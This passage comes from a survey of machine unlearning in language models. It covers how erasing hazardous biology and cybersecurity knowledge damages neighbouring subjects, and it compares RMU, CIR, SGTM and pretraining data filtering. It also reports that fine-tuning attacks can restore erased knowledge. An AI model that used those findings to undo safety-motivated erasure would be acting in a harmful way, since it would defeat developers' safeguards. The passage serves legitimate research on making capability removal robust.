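| WMDP cybersecurity | 42.9 | 24.9 | 45.8 | 29.2 |
| MMLU overall | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |
| College biology | 65.3 | 64.6 | 88.2 | 81.9 |
| Virology | 52.4 | 22.9 | 56.6 | 27.7 |
| College computer science | 50.0 | 47.0 | 67.0 | 52.0 |
| Computer security | 63.0 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |

Zephyr's overall MMLU score fell by only 1.5 points, while three earlier methods lowered it by about 5 to 17 points and removed less of the hazardous knowledge. But Zephyr lost all its knowledge of introductory virology. The overall score hardly reflects this because virology is one of 57 subjects, so a 30-point drop there lowers the average by half a point at most.

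Removal did wider damage to the larger model, Yi-34B. The four subjects in the table can account for only about 1.5 of the 3.9 points it lost overall, so most of the loss came from subjects less closely related to the removed topics.

The choice of retain set helps explain the damage to virology. Li and colleagues had collected texts on general biology and programming to protect those subjects, but erasure worked better with unrelated Wikipedia articles, because the more closely related texts tended to reteach the model the erased material. As a result, the training included nothing to preserve the model's knowledge of virology.

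### Harmless questions inside the benchmark

The benchmark mixes hazardous and harmless knowledge. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* classifies 20 of 128 sampled cybersecurity questions as harmless, such as one about the command that changes a file's permissions. A perfect erasure would preserve those answers, so if Zephyr knew them about as well as the rest, its ideal score after erasure would be about 28%, not 25%. CUT's score of 24.9% therefore suggests that it removed some harmless knowledge too.

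The texts supplied for erasure don't match the test questions well either. *SHRED* (2026) searched these texts for keywords from the correct answers and found at least one for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions. Many of the matches were accidental. To reduce a model to chance on the cybersecurity test, a method must therefore erase knowledge that the texts don't contain. Li and colleagues wanted this kind of generalisation, because nobody can list every hazardous fact. But a method that erases hazardous knowledge missing from its texts can also erase related harmless facts.

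A single score can hide both what a model has lost and what it still knows. *Beyond Single-Value Metrics* (2025) tested edited models on separate parts of a topic and found that some parts were largely unaffected even when overall accuracy suggested the erasure had worked.

### More selective erasure

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, attribute the damage unlearning does to other abilities to representations that many facts share. When they computed an update to erase "The capital of France is Paris", it acted on "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. Training can make "Paris" less likely by weakening its link to France, but also by weakening the model's knowledge of capitals or of how such a sentence continues.

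In each feed-forward layer, the weight update is a product of two vectors, the incoming activation and the gradient of the loss at the layer's output. CIR finds the directions in which these vectors vary most across the erasure texts, on the assumption that common directions carry general knowledge. It removes the average and the main 24 directions from the activations, and the average and the main 36 from the gradients, then computes the update from what is left. The projections for image models are similar, but they take the directions to avoid from a retain set.

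Sondej and Yang erased hazardous biology and cybersecurity facts from Llama-3.1-8B, stopping once the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. They then fine-tuned the model on other facts from the same topic to see whether the erased ones came back. After this attack, the remaining drop in accuracy was over 30 times as large as with the best competing method. General disruption was 30 times smaller, largely because the experiment allowed the competing methods to raise the loss by up to 3%. When held to the same 0.1% limit, none of them lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions by more than one point.

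They also found that the erasure achieved before the 0.1% limit survived the attack, while fine-tuning usually reversed any further erasure. Their explanation is that edits that break general representations are easy to undo, because ordinary text contains what the model needs to repair them. If so, much of the general damage is also repairable. However, loss on Wikipedia text is a broad measure and could miss a collapse in one subject, such as virology.

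Developers can also leave the weights unchanged and alter the activations while the model is running, as in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026). On Zephyr, this lowered the cybersecurity score from 43.1% to 26.5% and MMLU from 58.9% to 58.1%. For a method that does change the weights, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports lower scores on hazardous topics and slightly higher MMLU scores than RMU on two models.

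Ordinary exams also miss harm caused by other text in the prompt. If hazardous words turn a model's activations into noise, they may spoil its answer to a harmless question in the same prompt. *RA²* (2026) tests for this by placing a hazardous question before a harmless one, such as an algebra problem, and scoring only the answer to the harmless one.

### Can a topic be separated from its surroundings?

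Critics of unlearning argue that connected knowledge limits what a developer can remove. Suppose a model has learned that a village is in Bavaria and that Bavaria is in Germany. Erasing the statement that the village is in Germany achieves little, because the model can infer it from the other two facts. The developer would have to erase one of those facts, weaken the model's ability to reason, or block only this inference. The first two options damage abilities the developer wants to keep, and the third is hard to teach reliably.

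A developer may have to erase more harmless facts if a hazardous fact can be inferred in several ways. For example, if it follows from each of three separate pairs of harmless facts, the developer has to erase at least one fact from every pair. Removing further hazardous facts requires fewer additional erasures if they depend on the same harmless ones, so this argument doesn't show that damage must accelerate as more hazardous facts are removed. It also doesn't show that a model can make these inferences in practice, since a dangerous procedure may require many steps.

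The usual reply is that many facts have few connections to other knowledge. Nobody can deduce a private phone number from general knowledge, so a model can lose it without losing anything else. Some hazardous knowledge may be similar. Li and colleagues argue that a model could forget the history of weapons programmes with little effect on general biology or work on countermeasures. They are less hopeful about cybersecurity, where defenders use most of the same knowledge as attackers. This fits the information-theoretic limit, under which the unavoidable loss depends on how much information the erased and retained concepts share.

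Another objection is that training a network to predict text leaves the same weights supporting many abilities, so a developer can't cut one out as a separate part. On this view, an edit that takes little compute only suppresses an ability, and actually removing it means rebuilding much of the network.

Experiments with distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs, support this objection. Researchers trained two models to imitate one that had never learned a topic. The first started from the weights of a model that knew the topic, and the second from random weights. Both matched the target outputs, but the first relearned the topic much faster, apparently because its weights had retained the knowledge.

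This is evidence that removal is hard, but it doesn't show that removal must damage other abilities. A model can suppress a topic and still do everything else well, as the first imitator did.

*Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) makes the model forget everything outside one chosen field, so it doesn't need to define which topics are hazardous. That may suit a specialised tool, but the paper advises against it for general assistants. Even in a specialised model, the method only suppressed the hazardous abilities. After further training on 400 ordinary examples, attacks on the model succeeded about 40% of the time.

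### Models that never learned the topic

A model trained without the hazardous topic provides a control. If it does as well on everything else as a model trained on all the data, then the drop in an edited model's general scores must come from the erasing operation rather than the missing topic.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list linked to hazardous biology, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. A milder version used a classifier in the final training stage to put back documents that looked harmless. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered ones saw some documents more than once.

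The team saw no loss of unrelated abilities when they tested the filtered models on everyday reasoning, reading comprehension and the MMLU subjects outside biology. The models also couldn't easily learn the topic later, even after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of related text.

The control is weaker for the subjects closest to the hazardous topics. O'Brien and colleagues measured high-school and college biology separately but left out virology because it overlaps too much with the hazardous questions. Their results don't show whether a model can answer introductory virology questions if it lacks the hazardous knowledge. For more distant subjects, the results indicate that CUT caused most of the losses on Yi-34B, although the two experiments used different models.

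They also applied an erasure method, circuit breaking, to the model trained on unfiltered data. The method trains small adapters that make the activations for hazardous text perpendicular to the original ones. It harmed general abilities about as little as filtering did, so even editing a trained model need not do much damage to its other abilities. However, fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the erasure.

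Filtering can discard harmless documents along with hazardous ones. Shilov and colleagues point out in their work on removable parameters that, to catch 98% of hazardous documents, O'Brien and colleagues' classifier flags so many harmless ones that only 44% of what it flags is hazardous. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens instead, because an otherwise harmless document may contain a few unwanted passages.

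These effects would add up over many topics. If each of ten filters independently removed 8.4% of documents, about 41% would remain. Filters for related topics would overlap, leaving more documents, and more precise filters would remove fewer. Nobody has shown that a model stays equally capable after ten such removals.

### Confining a topic to removable weights

A developer can also keep the hazardous texts but control where the model stores what it learns from them. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which reserves some attention heads and feed-forward units for the topic. Texts labelled as belonging to the topic can update only the reserved weights. For texts labelled as harmless, the method switches those weights off, so the model learns to work without them. Unlabelled texts update all the weights.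 After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

The team tested SGTM on a model with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the topic to remove. At any given level of general ability, SGTM removed more biology knowledge than either of two data filters, one that left out only biology articles and a stricter one that also left out medicine, chemistry and environmental science. SGTM slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6%, so the model needed more computation to reach the same level.

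After erasure with RMU, the model needed 13 million tokens of biology text to relearn the topic. With SGTM it needed 92 million, the same as with the stricter filter.

SGTM partly answers the objection that networks don't organise themselves by ability. They may not do so by default, but training can make them do it for a chosen topic. The developer has to choose the topic before training, so the method doesn't help with existing models. The evidence comes from small models, although less topic knowledge leaked into the other weights as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

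Timing matters even for a method as crude as gradient ascent, which ruined several models in the long deletion sequences. *DETER* (2026) used it during pretraining, in addition to filtering, and found only limited harm to retained abilities. The topic was also substantially harder to relearn than after filtering alone or RMU. The harm may have been limited because the model was still learning its other abilities and could build them around the suppression.

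### Erasing each subject in turn

Safety researchers have proposed a grid test to map the damage systematically. A developer takes a set of subjects, such as the 57 in MMLU, erases each one from a fresh copy of the model, and tests every copy on all the subjects. The MMLU results would fill a 57-by-57 table. Scores on the diagonal, where the erased and tested subjects are the same, should fall to 25%, and the other scores should not change.

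A fair measure counts only the ability above the level of guessing. If a retained subject scores a before the erasure and b afterwards, the share that survives is

(b − 25) / (a − 25).

Li and colleagues come closest to measuring how erasing one subject affects each of the others. They used RMU to erase physics, law and economics separately from Zephyr. For each erasure, they report results for the erased subject, one closely related area and MMLU as a whole, but not for every other subject.

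| Erased subject | Its own score | Related area | Score in related area | Share surviving | MMLU overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 38.8 → 27.0 | Mathematics | 34.6 → 29.2 | 44% | 58.6 → 57.1 |
| Law | 56.7 → 27.8 | Jurisprudence | 71.3 → 37.0 | 26% | 58.6 → 54.5 |
| Economics | 60.2 → 27.3 | Econometrics | 45.6 → 41.2 | 79% | 58.6 → 55.0 |

The model's mathematics score fell only slightly in points, but the drop was more than half of its margin above random guessing. That fraction is uncertain because the model was weak at mathematics before the removal.

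The overall scores include the erased subject, so part of each drop is intended. Law makes up 1,655 of about 14,000 MMLU questions. If every question counts equally, the intended loss in law accounts for about 3.4 points of the 4.1-point drop. Economics has 628 questions, which account for about 1.5 points of its 3.6-point drop. Erasing economics therefore seems to have done more damage to the rest of the exam, even though the subject closest to economics lost less than the one closest to law. A full grid of scores by subject would show where that damage fell.

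Overlap between the questions probably didn't make the collapse in jurisprudence unavoidable. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) trained a classifier to recognise questions on the three erased subjects. The classifier mistook only 8 of 108 jurisprudence questions for law, 2 of 370 mathematics questions for physics, and none of 114 econometrics questions for economics. A method that acts only on recognised questions could therefore leave nearly all questions in these neighbouring subjects alone. But telling questions apart is easier than separating the knowledge needed to answer them, so this doesn't prove that an edit to the weights could be equally precise.

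Even a complete grid wouldn't show how damage accumulates, because each row starts from a fresh copy of the model. To measure that, a developer would have to erase several subjects from the same copy, one after another, and compare the total loss with the sum of the losses in the separate rows. A model might, for example, keep its knowledge of toxicology after losing either biology or chemistry, but not after losing both.

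No published study appears to have erased hazardous topics from a model's weights one after another and tested the model on all other subjects at each step. Li and colleagues erased two topics at once, and the studies with long sequences of deletions removed individual texts and books rather than topics.

The closest experiment, in *ICCU* (Pan and Wang, 2026), leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds biology, cybersecurity and chemistry in sequence as written rules for which questions to refuse. After all three were added, Qwen3-14B refused 94% to 96% of the hazardous questions and 3.3% of the MMLU questions. The order of the topics doesn't affect the final set of rules, and adding a topic can only increase refusals. The experiment therefore can't show how much ability a model would lose if developers erased the same three topics from its weights.
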